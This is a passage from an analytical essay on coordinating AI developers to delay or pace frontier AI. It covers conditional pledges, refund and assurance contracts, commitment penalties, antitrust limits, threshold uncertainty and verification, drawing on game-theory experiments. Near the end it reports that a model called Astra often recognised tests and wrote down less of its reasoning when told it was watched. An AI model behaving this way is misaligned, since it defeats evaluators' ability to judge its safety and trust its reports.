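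Companies that polluted more for their size were also more likely to take part. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work. The programme had attracted some of the industry's dirtier companies and apparently done little to change them, so counting its members would have been a misleading way to judge whether it was making the industry cleaner.

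In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 1,867 factories from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar factories outside it. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that the programme made accidents at members' plants much less likely.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes may work best for measures that companies already have some reason to take on their own. The accord could then be quite effective at preventing AI agents from hacking other companies, which embarrasses their developers, but much less effective at persuading developers to delay a profitable model.

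The accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme by requiring external auditors from the start. It also involves six famous companies instead of well over a hundred, so a signatory that does nothing will find it harder to go unnoticed. But King and Lenox could expose the programme's weakness only because the law required members and non-members alike to report the same pollution figures to the Toxics Release Inventory. AI developers have no equivalent, so if the accord's signatories turned out to be no more careful than Amazon or Microsoft, outsiders could take years to find out.

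## Conditional pledges, refunds and moving first

A report can only record what companies have already done, so some company has to act first. A developer can make a conditional pledge without acting first, because the pledge takes effect only if a stated number of others make it too.

The six developers with requirements of 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 stalled at one contributor when they could react only to one another's actions. Now suppose each tells a trusted intermediary how many others it needs. The intermediary starts with everyone who has pledged, removes any developer that would have too few others contributing with it, and rechecks the rest until no more need removing. Here it removes nobody, because each developer would have five others and none needs more than five. All six pledges therefore take effect together.

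Pledges start from the largest possible group, so a gap among the lowest requirements doesn't matter, but refusals do. If one of the developers that need three others refused to pledge, the one that needs five others would drop out too. The remaining four would each still have three others, which is enough for all of them. But if all six had insisted on five others, a single refusal would have left no contributors.

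A conditional pledge also lets a developer commit without being confident that others will contribute. In version (a), where the measure needs four contributors and only they benefit, contributing without a pledge was worthwhile only if each of the others was at least 36% likely to contribute. A developer that pledges to contribute if three others do will get a payoff of either 3 or 0, so it should pledge however pessimistic it is about the others. In version (b), where everyone benefits, the pledge removes the risk of wasting a contribution, but developers still have an incentive to free-ride.

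Stricter conditions can deal with that temptation too. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*, study pledges in which each person states how many contributors there must be before they will contribute. The mechanism then selects the largest group whose members' conditions are all met, and those members contribute.

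The game that Fischbacher and colleagues used shows why conditional pledges can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of four people had 20 tokens, and someone who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44. Suppose each person pledges to give everything only if all four do. If one withdraws, the other pledges lapse and that person ends with 20, compared with 32 for staying in, so the pledges turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

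Looser pledges leave people open to exploitation. If three of the four pledge to give when two others do, they end with 24 each while the fourth, who pledged nothing, gets 44. Reischmann and Oechssler show that if people keep adjusting their pledges to avoid this, they settle only on outcomes where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off. In their experiments, groups using the mechanism contributed more than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions. Six AI companies would have fewer chances to adjust, and a single holdout can defeat the strict pledges that prevent exploitation.

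### Refunds

With a refund, contributors pay first and get their money back if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, worked out what this should achieve when people can contribute any amount. Suppose six developers could build a joint testing laboratory that costs 12 and is worth 4 to each. If each offers 2, they can pay for it, and each ends up 2 ahead. None wants to offer less, because the total would then fall short and the laboratory would not be built. Uneven splits are also equilibria, provided the offers add up to exactly 12 and nobody pays more than 4.

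Everyone offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since one developer's 2 wouldn't build anything. But with a refund, offering 2 wouldn't cost that developer anything either. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude equilibria that depend on pointless choices or on complete certainty that nobody else will make a mistake. The remaining outcomes are exactly the "core", the outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by itself. In this example, the developers build the laboratory and nobody pays more than it is worth to them.

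Real groups do less well, partly because the theory allows many possible splits and gives no way to choose among them. In a fundraising experiment, List and Lucking-Reiley approached 3,000 households on behalf of a university and found that promising a refund raised contributions by about 20%. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) found that a refund makes groups more efficient only if their members have little to give relative to the threshold. They argue that it helps only where contributions in many groups would otherwise fall towards zero. The leading AI companies could easily afford a testing laboratory, so the promise of a refund probably wouldn't persuade them to fund one.

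### Paying contributors when the group fails

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that a sponsor offer everyone a contract that goes beyond a refund. If enough people sign, the signers pay for the public good. If too few sign, the signers pay nothing and the sponsor gives each of them a bonus.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5 in version (b). A developer that signs when at most two others do gets 0.5 instead of nothing, and if exactly three others sign, it gets 3 instead of nothing. Nobody signing is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If four or more sign, the sponsor owes nothing. If the measure needed all six developers, signing would be best whatever the others did, and in this sense the contract is "dominant".

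The bonus does little to reduce free riding. When nothing determines which four of the six should sign, and all six sign with the same probability, the measure fails about 12% of the time, compared with 15% without a refund or bonus.

In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2019) made the bonus proportional to each person's pledge. While a project is short of its target, people can earn a larger bonus by pledging more, which brings the project closer to its target. If they value the project enough, it succeeds in equilibrium and the sponsor pays no bonuses. On a laboratory version of a crowdfunding site, these bonuses substantially increased the share of projects that reached their targets.

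A third design pays a fixed sum only to people who offered at least a set price. Li, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, show that such payments eliminate the equilibria in which the group fails. In the laboratory, groups succeeded more often with the payments, and many people offered exactly the set price. Li and colleagues attribute most failures to people misjudging what the others will do, rather than to groups settling into a bad equilibrium.

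An earlier experiment shows how much the size of the payment matters. Liu, Li and Swallow (2017), in *Assurance Payments for Threshold Public Goods Provision*, asked groups to raise 30 units over 25 rounds. In groups of five, the good was worth 10 to each member. In groups of ten, it was worth between 3 and 12, depending on the person. The payment always equaled the minimum offer that qualified for it.

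| Payment if the group failed | Success rate, groups of five | Success rate, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 49% |
| **4.3** | not tested | 45% |
| **6** | 70% | 69% |
| **7.5** | not tested | 63% |

The result for 4.3 was poor because only six of the ten people valued the good at more than 4.3, and six offers of 4.3 come to 25.8, less than the 30 needed. Five people valued it at more than 6 and four at more than 7.5, so offers of those amounts come to exactly 30 in both cases. An assurance payment works partly by suggesting how much to give, so the suggested amounts have to add up to the total needed. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) also got the largest improvement from a medium payment when there were several units of a good to pay for.

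Someone has to fund these promises, because even with a payment of 6, about three attempts in ten failed. If four people in a group of five each offer 6 and the last offers nothing, the sponsor owes 24, most of what the good would have cost, and the group still doesn't get the good. A foundation or a government could take that risk for a testing laboratory, but compensating several AI companies for a failed delay would be far more expensive.

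A sponsor's money also can't fully compensate a developer for losing three months while a rival keeps training. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

For a delay, the developers therefore have to settle who is taking part before anybody stops work. Pledges let them do this, which is an advantage over refunds, but pledges protect a developer only until the delay begins. If a rival then breaks its word, the developer loses the time that passes before it notices. Dividing a three-month delay into two-week periods, each starting only after the developers have checked on one another, would limit the loss to about two weeks.

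### Agreements that start at a minimum size

International treaties often use a conditional pledge of this kind. A country ratifies the treaty but isn't bound by it until enough others have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in January 1989. An agreement among AI developers could similarly require its members to account for a minimum share of the computing power used for frontier training, so that several small companies couldn't trigger it while the largest stayed out.

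A minimum protects the early signatories and can also give them a reason to stay. If an agreement needs four of six developers and exactly four have signed, it ends as soon as one of them leaves, so in version (b) none of them wants to leave. The other two still have no reason to join, and raising the minimum to six to bring them in would give each of the six a veto.

A country with a veto can use it to bargain or to keep an agreement from taking effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia's 17%. This gave Russia a strong bargaining position until it ratified in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, must be ratified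 by all of 44 named countries. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it still isn't in force 30 years later.

Anthropic's June statement on slowing down applied only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that one of them never will, so Anthropic will never have to keep its word. A pledge to slow down if at least three or four named competitors did the same would be much riskier to make, and so more informative.

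### What a promise proves

These devices work only if people keep their pledges. Game theorists call a promise "cheap talk" if it binds nobody and making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk might seem to be enough in an assurance game, since a developer that expects others to believe its promise has good reason to keep it.

Robert Aumann disputed this in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if the other defects, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but cooperating is the better choice only for a player who is more than 87.5% confident that the other will cooperate. A cautious player who has decided to defect would still like the other to cooperate, because 8 is more than 7, and so has a reason to promise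 cooperation. A player who intends to cooperate would make the same promise, so the promise doesn't prove what either player will do.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply to the original two-developer game, because a developer that didn't contribute got 0 whatever its rival did and so had nothing to gain by lying. It does apply if a developer that keeps going gains customers from one that slows down, which is surely closer to the position of AI companies. Their promises to slow down therefore deserve some suspicion, even if each would prefer a joint slowdown.

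Gary Charness tested the objection in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) by letting one player in each pair send the other a message about the sender's own choice. Contrary to Aumann's argument, cooperation was high when senders wrote the message before choosing. It was much lower when they chose first, although the payoffs were the same. Receivers seem to have trusted a statement of intention more than a report of a choice already made, which the sender might want to disguise.

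Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) got a result more favourable to Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* They let both players send messages and compared games with different payoffs. Talking moved players towards the better equilibrium even in Aumann's kind of game, where a player wants the other to cooperate regardless of their own plans, but it was less effective there than in a game where nobody gains from lying. If Charness's result carries over to companies, a promise to delay is worth more before a developer has scheduled its next training run than after.

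A company's record also affects whether rivals trust its next pledge. Anthropic had committed to not going ahead with dangerous models, whatever other developers did, but later dropped that commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited the company with announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that abandoning it made future coordination harder, both among laboratories and with governments.

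### Penalties for breaking a commitment

A penalty can make a promise credible even to a company that would gain by breaking it. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each of two developers, but one that races while the other holds back gets 5. If each has posted a bond, as in Mengesha's proposed registry, losing more than 2 makes cheating unprofitable. If cheating has only a 50% chance of being detected, the bond has to exceed 4. A secret lead in AI might be worth billions of dollars, so a bond would have to be very large or detection very reliable.

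*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties to a model of an AI race in which two teams compete for a large prize. Safe work has a small cost and proceeds at a speed of 1, while unsafe work has no cost and is faster, at 1.5 in the main example. An unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy the strategies that have done well.

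At these speeds, safety is better for the teams collectively once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but without help they tend to settle on it only when the risk passes 78%. Between these figures, if we ignore the small running costs, the payoffs put the teams in a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67% and in an assurance game above that. Even at a risk of 70%, a team should choose safety only if it is at least about 82% sure that its rival will.

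Han and colleagues then allowed the teams to commit to safety before starting. A commitment takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team commits and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A partner that slows the other team also slows itself. A team that refuses to commit can take risks without penalty.

In the lower part of the troublesome range, the most common strategy was conditional contribution with a penalty. Teams using it committed, worked safely if the other team also committed, raced if it didn't, and punished cheating. The commitments reduced unsafe work in this range compared with punishment alone, and enforcement by an institution gave similar results. However, when punishing hurt the punisher a lot relative to its effect on the cheater, some teams committed and then cheated.

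Voluntary commitments also work better in the model than penalties for all unsafe work, because teams that decline to commit can still take risks that are worth taking. This conclusion is less convincing for catastrophic risks. In the model, a reckless team loses its own winnings in a disaster, whereas the disasters that worry frontier developers would also harm the companies that had made the commitment. It is also unclear how one AI company could slow another's research. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the reputation of a company that breaks its commitment, and think legal contracts could enforce the commitments.

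### Going first

A developer can also act without any agreement and hope that others follow. This works well in the two-developer game because once one developer has visibly adopted the measure, its rival gets 3 by joining and 0 by not joining, so it joins. The first mover no longer has to worry about whether the rival trusts it, only about whether the rival actually prefers joining to racing.

List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising experiment suggests that early contributions can be more persuasive than guarantees. Households gave nearly six times as much when the university announced that it already had 67% of its goal as when it announced 10%. Offering a refund had a far smaller effect. The comparison with AI is loose, because the households weren't competing with the university and a nearly complete project leaves less for others to do. But the result is a good reason to expect several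 large developers that start together to persuade others more than one small developer would.

Other developers can follow a first mover only if they can see that it has moved. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run, so outsiders can't confirm that the company postponed it. The post still argues that Anthropic did move something, because the prospectus for its stock market flotation had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A rival has much less evidence of how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming the dates.

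The effect of moving first also depends on which company does it. In his November essay, Amodei says that setting an example works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started an argument among people who mostly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop building advanced AI whether or not others do.

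Mowshowitz's reply summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause would be the best outcome but probably won't happen. Much of the hope for a good future therefore depends on a fallback, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies stop and their worried employees resign, the fallback gets worse. Alexander thinks people should campaign for a global pause while preparing for its failure. In terms of the two-developer game, he thinks that others are unlikely to follow and that stopping alone would do far more harm than just wasting effort.

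*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. The second choice is a conditional pledge with a small minimum number of participants.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the opposing plan. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause that a company could reverse. The company announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

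A developer risks much less if it can reverse its pause. Suppose the measure is a three-month delay with the usual cost of 1 and benefit of 4, and a developer tries one month before deciding whether to go on. If its rival doesn't respond, it has lost about a third instead of 1. The trial is then worthwhile if there is a 10% chance that the rival will respond by joining, compared with the 25% needed to justify committing to all three months at the outset. This assumes that the rival can notice and decide within a month, which is optimistic for a large company with a training run under way.

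Irving also disputes the assumption that a company will find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to pause. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and refine the definition later with others. A conditional promise would commit it to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often be unable to tell which of its competitor conditions applies, which supports Irving's argument.

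The reversible pause only partly avoids this problem, because the company still has to judge whether its rivals have joined when it decides whether to resume. A rival might slow down without announcing it, or announce a slowdown that changes little. But by then the company has already stopped, which gives its rivals something definite to respond to, and it can judge them by what they did rather than what they might do.

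Mowshowitz accepts much of Alexander's reasoning. He agrees that a global pause is unlikely enough for the fallback to matter, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the fallback would suffer if every safety-minded company and employee stopped. But he doubts that each additional resignation or pause would hurt it, and expects reasonable efforts of this kind to help even without a global pause. He flatly rejects the argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because somebody else would build it anyway.

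Much of the disagreement is about how good the fallback is. Alexander thinks a really good version of it would have a more than 90% chance of working. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka finds it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, a company that stops gives up little of value even if nobody follows, whereas it gives up a great deal if Alexander is right.

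Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's fallback of staying ahead amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys accelerate to get there first. A rival that sees a safety-minded company accelerating may reasonably conclude that the company would never stop. Each careful company that keeps going, even for good reasons, can therefore make the mutual pause Alexander prefers harder to reach.

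Countries could also make a reversible first move. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China of American seriousness, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

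### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow AI development together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including "naked" agreements between competitors to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to pace AI development as one of these, in which case even a good safety justification would probably not save it. Violators can face criminal charges, and private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

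The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument of this kind. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An AI company would be making a similar claim, though with a better factual case, given what its own agents have done.

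The wording and purpose of an agreement matter a lot. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a plan to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favorably than a promise to slow down collectively. Existing law partly protects joint research, but such research needs assurance least, because companies can already fund a shared laboratory with refundable contributions. A joint delay needs more assurance because a single rival can defeat it, yet it is the hardest to defend legally.

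Conditional pledges are especially awkward under antitrust law. A developer reassures its rivals most by saying exactly what it will stop, for how long and how many others must join. But that precision makes the pledge look like an offer to restrict output, which the others accept by making matching pledges. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes taken action against companies that invited competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted. Inspections could also cause trouble by showing competitors one another's plans. Anthropic's June proposal would probably rely on laboratories checking one another during a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

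Moving first has a legal advantage. Section 1 covers agreements, so a company may slow down on its own and a rival may independently decide to follow, but the two can't arrange this between them. This favours Irving's kind of pause over a pledge that companies negotiate together, although executives would have to be careful about what they said to one another while waiting for a response.

Governments can remove the obstacle, and Amodei suggested in September that they might do so through official mediation or antitrust waivers. A waiver would have to be narrow enough that the companies couldn't use it to fix prices. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that would restrict them all, so the companies could jointly ask Congress to impose a delay that they couldn't safely agree to among themselves.

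## Where the threshold model fails

In the six-developer example, everyone knows that the measure needs four contributors, that three would achieve nothing and that any four will do, and everyone can see who has contributed. Real AI developers can't be sure of any of this. Some of these simplifications make cooperation look harder than it is, while others hide ways it could fail.

### If nobody knows the threshold

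Economists have studied uncertain thresholds mostly in connection with climate change, where warming past some unknown point might cause a catastrophe. A treaty would be much easier to keep if countries knew the threshold. Barrett argues that when the loss is large enough, the danger is enough to make countries keep the agreement, because a country that cut back its efforts would suffer the catastrophe too.

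Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Players cooperated even when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. This makes sense, since someone with equal chances of losing €10 or €20 has about as much reason to contribute as someone certain to lose €15. But when players were unsure where the threshold was, the game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

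A follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. It put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. In one version, the threshold was fixed at 150 chips. In the other four, a computerised wheel picked it from a range averaging 150 after everyone had contributed.

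| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | none | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | none | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | none for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The payoffs predict the sharp drop between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, each chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips, the cut is only 5 percentage points, worth €0.75. The benefit of a chip equals its cost at a range of 15.8 chips, and beyond that a selfish player stops buying expensive chips. Everyone would still have been better off if all ten players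 had contributed enough to be safe.

The same thing can happen to the six developers in version (b), where everyone benefits. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be three, four or five contributors. Within that range, each contribution adds a third to the chance of success, which is worth 1.33 to the contributor and costs 1. There is then an equilibrium in which five developers contribute, one more than if the threshold were known to be four. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any number from two to six, each contribution adds at most a fifth, worth 0.8, so whatever the others do, no developer has a selfish reason to contribute.

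Mengesha applies these experiments to AI and warns that developers with different beliefs about unacceptable risk could fail in the same way. Mengesha argues that uncertainty makes each party doubt that the others will act. Such doubt may well arise, but the main reason cooperation fails in Barrett and Dannenberg's game is that a wide range of possible thresholds removes the incentive to contribute, even for a player who trusts everyone else. A registry of companies' plans would therefore help less than Mengesha hopes. Mengesha also says that cooperation collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain, but the 2012 experiment contradicts this.

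Nobody knows the threshold for AI safety. For a joint delay, this means not knowing how many companies must take part or how long they must wait. Amodei's hope that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk gives some idea of how loose the estimates are. He didn't offer this range as a threshold, but its upper end is twice its lower end, as in the version of the experiment where hardly anyone kept their pledges.

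Groups seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did worst when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, which is the position AI developers are in. But groups did better when members shared the burden fairly and signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

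Developers could also agree on a threshold without discovering the real one. Climate negotiators did this in the Copenhagen Accord, which adopted a limit of 2°C (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013). *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes that AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. A test result is far more definite than a guess about when AI becomes uncontrollable, so it settles when developers should act. But a developer that privately doubts that its own pause matters will still be tempted not to pause.

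A better remedy is to reserve the benefit for contributors, as in version (a). In that version, if the threshold could be anything from two to six, a developer should contribute once it expects two others to, whereas it would need to expect three if it knew the threshold was four. Companies could limit a safety certificate or access to shared research to contributors, but they can't exclude anyone from the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

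### When every contribution helps a little

Some risks may have no threshold. Suppose each of six developers has a 3% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident, independently of the others, and a safety measure reduces this to 1%. Without the measure, the chance that at least one developer causes an accident in a given year is 16.7%. If one developer adopts it, the chance falls to 15.0%, and if all six do, it falls to 5.9%.

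The first developer to adopt the measure reduces the total risk by 1.7 percentage points and the last by 1.9 points, so the value of adopting it hardly depends on what the others do. A developer should adopt the measure alone if it costs less than 1.7% of what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe. The developer has an assurance problem only if the cost is between 1.7% and 1.9% of that loss.

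If the measure costs 5% of that loss, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that adopts it alone loses money, but saves the six of them together about 10% of one developer's loss. Promises that the others will join don't help, so they need a law or a penalty. If the measure costs 1%, a developer gains by adopting it alone. One that says it is waiting for its competitors is making an excuse, and the public is in more danger while it waits.

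Gradual risks can also create assurance problems. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk starts at zero and rises smoothly as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety. Both firms racing and both firms pacing can still each be an equilibrium, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. If that firm keeps racing, the other can't reduce the risk by slowing down.

A company can reasonably ask for assurance before it delays a model, but it has much less reason to ask before it secures its own systems against accidents. Many cases in between are hard for outsiders to judge, because companies know far more about what a measure would cost.

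Barrett and Dannenberg's results give some reason for optimism about the cheaper measures. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, most players contributed either nothing or ten chips, the most they could buy at €0.10 each. Even these chips cost a player more than they returned, so some players were still willing to make a small sacrifice after giving up on preventing the catastrophe.

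### Leaders, laggards and outsiders

A count of four contributors also means little when developers are as unequal as AI developers are, because one company with a long lead may achieve more than the four weakest together. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, those two could arrange a short delay by themselves, and either could prevent one by refusing.

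The length of the lead depends on which developers are left out, and those that publish their models' weights are quite close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on a common scale and measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar average lag of about four months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

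If every company with a proprietary model stopped improving it, and the developer of Kimi continued at the pace the leaders had kept over the previous three months, Kimi would catch up in three months. A three-month delay could therefore work without Kimi's developer. In a one-year delay, however, the most advanced models would come from a developer outside the agreement for the last nine months, and nobody could recall those models once their weights were public.

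The real margin could be longer. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Outsiders may also find it harder to advance when they have nobody to copy. In September, three American agencies said that Chinese developers had aggressively extracted capabilities from leading American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, a pause by the leaders would also slow the followers, provided the leaders stopped releasing new models too.

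China could be persuaded to join, but its first response was discouraging. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had proposed cooperating with China while still denying it advanced chips, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondered what cooperation on those terms would look like. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" was no more encouraging.

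China might still accept a better offer. Its foreign ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, and its minister of state security had called for faster work on managing the risks. By November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not commit either country to a joint delay, but it could help each learn whether the other is worried.

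The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses Roussel and colleagues' model of a leading and a lagging country to argue that the essay's two aims conflict. The model's formulas support this criticism. With low technological uncertainty and no payoff for the loser, an equally matched country would join a pause if it thought a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If chip controls raised the leader's chance of winning to 73%, the laggard would join only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 2.8 times as bad. At 88%, it would have to think a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad.

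But the same controls make it safer for the leader to pause alone. If a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses while the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Since a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and none if both pause. A government that has given up on China joining might therefore want both the chip controls and the pause, but one that still hopes for an agreement should worry that the controls make one less likely.

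### What counts as contributing

The threshold model assumes that a developer either contributes or doesn't, but safety work varies in quality. Suppose a measure needs the equivalent of four full contributions. If all six developers adopt it but each does only 60% of the work, a published count will show six out of six, even though their work adds up to only 3.6 full contributions and the measure fails. Even when every developer takes part, they still have to agree on what each is supposed to do.

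Slowing down is particularly difficult to define. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and China, that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" it to a pause. A model can improve at programming but not at biology, and its developer may have a better version it hasn't released. Two companies could both slow down by their own measures while each thought the other was speeding up. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of rapid progress, which suggests that even one company finds it hard to settle on a definition.

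The New Indian Express contrasts pacing with the American and Soviet agreements that limited missiles, which Amodei has used as a model. Satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The newspaper notes that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance.

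That treaty suggests a partial solution of limiting only what others can check. Computing power is the obvious choice, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips. But Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel when engineers can build a more efficient engine. If developers halve the computing power they use for training but double the efficiency of their methods, they can train equally capable models. DeepSeek's 2025 model reportedly rivalled the best American ones with a fraction of the computing power.

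Developers could instead agree to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities, as Alaga and Schuett propose. This assumes that tests can detect those capabilities. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra often recognised tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company might therefore sincerely promise to release only safe models and be unable to tell whether it had kept the promise.

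Embedded evaluators can see much more than a satellite can, but they have to remain independent of the people they are watching. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will, because entry-level jobs at Anthropic can pay around $400,000, and an evaluator with similar skills who works in the same building for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf argues that supervision inside banks works only because a government requires it and can impose large fines. This is a good reason to give evaluators government backing, though even an evaluator who hopes to be hired may notice a large training run that the company had promised to delay.

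In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pacing even when their progress is hidden, if the risk of disaster is high enough. Secretly racing then isn't worth the danger, no matter how long each firm takes to discover what the other has built. But racing together is also an equilibrium, so the firms still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

### A game that may not repeat

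A reversible pause, or a delay split into short stages, protects a developer only if it can catch up after discovering that a rival has cheated. Catching up gets harder as AI takes over more of the research. Rodriguez reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

Suppose two developers start level, and automated research improves each one's systems by 20% a month. If the first stops for a month and the second doesn't, the second moves 20% ahead. A year after the pause began, the first developer is still one month behind, but the absolute gap between their systems is more than seven times what it was when the pause ended. If the developers mostly care about who gets somewhere first, the pause still sets the first developer back only a month. But if a more capable system lets its owner take the other's customers,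 buy up scarce chips or attack the other's computers, the first developer may never recover.

In the original two-developer game, raising the loss from pausing alone from 1 to 7 would raise the critical belief from 25% to 70%. Short instalments would also help less, because if research ran ten times as fast, a developer that took two weeks to discover that a rival had cheated would lose as much progress as it would in about five months now.

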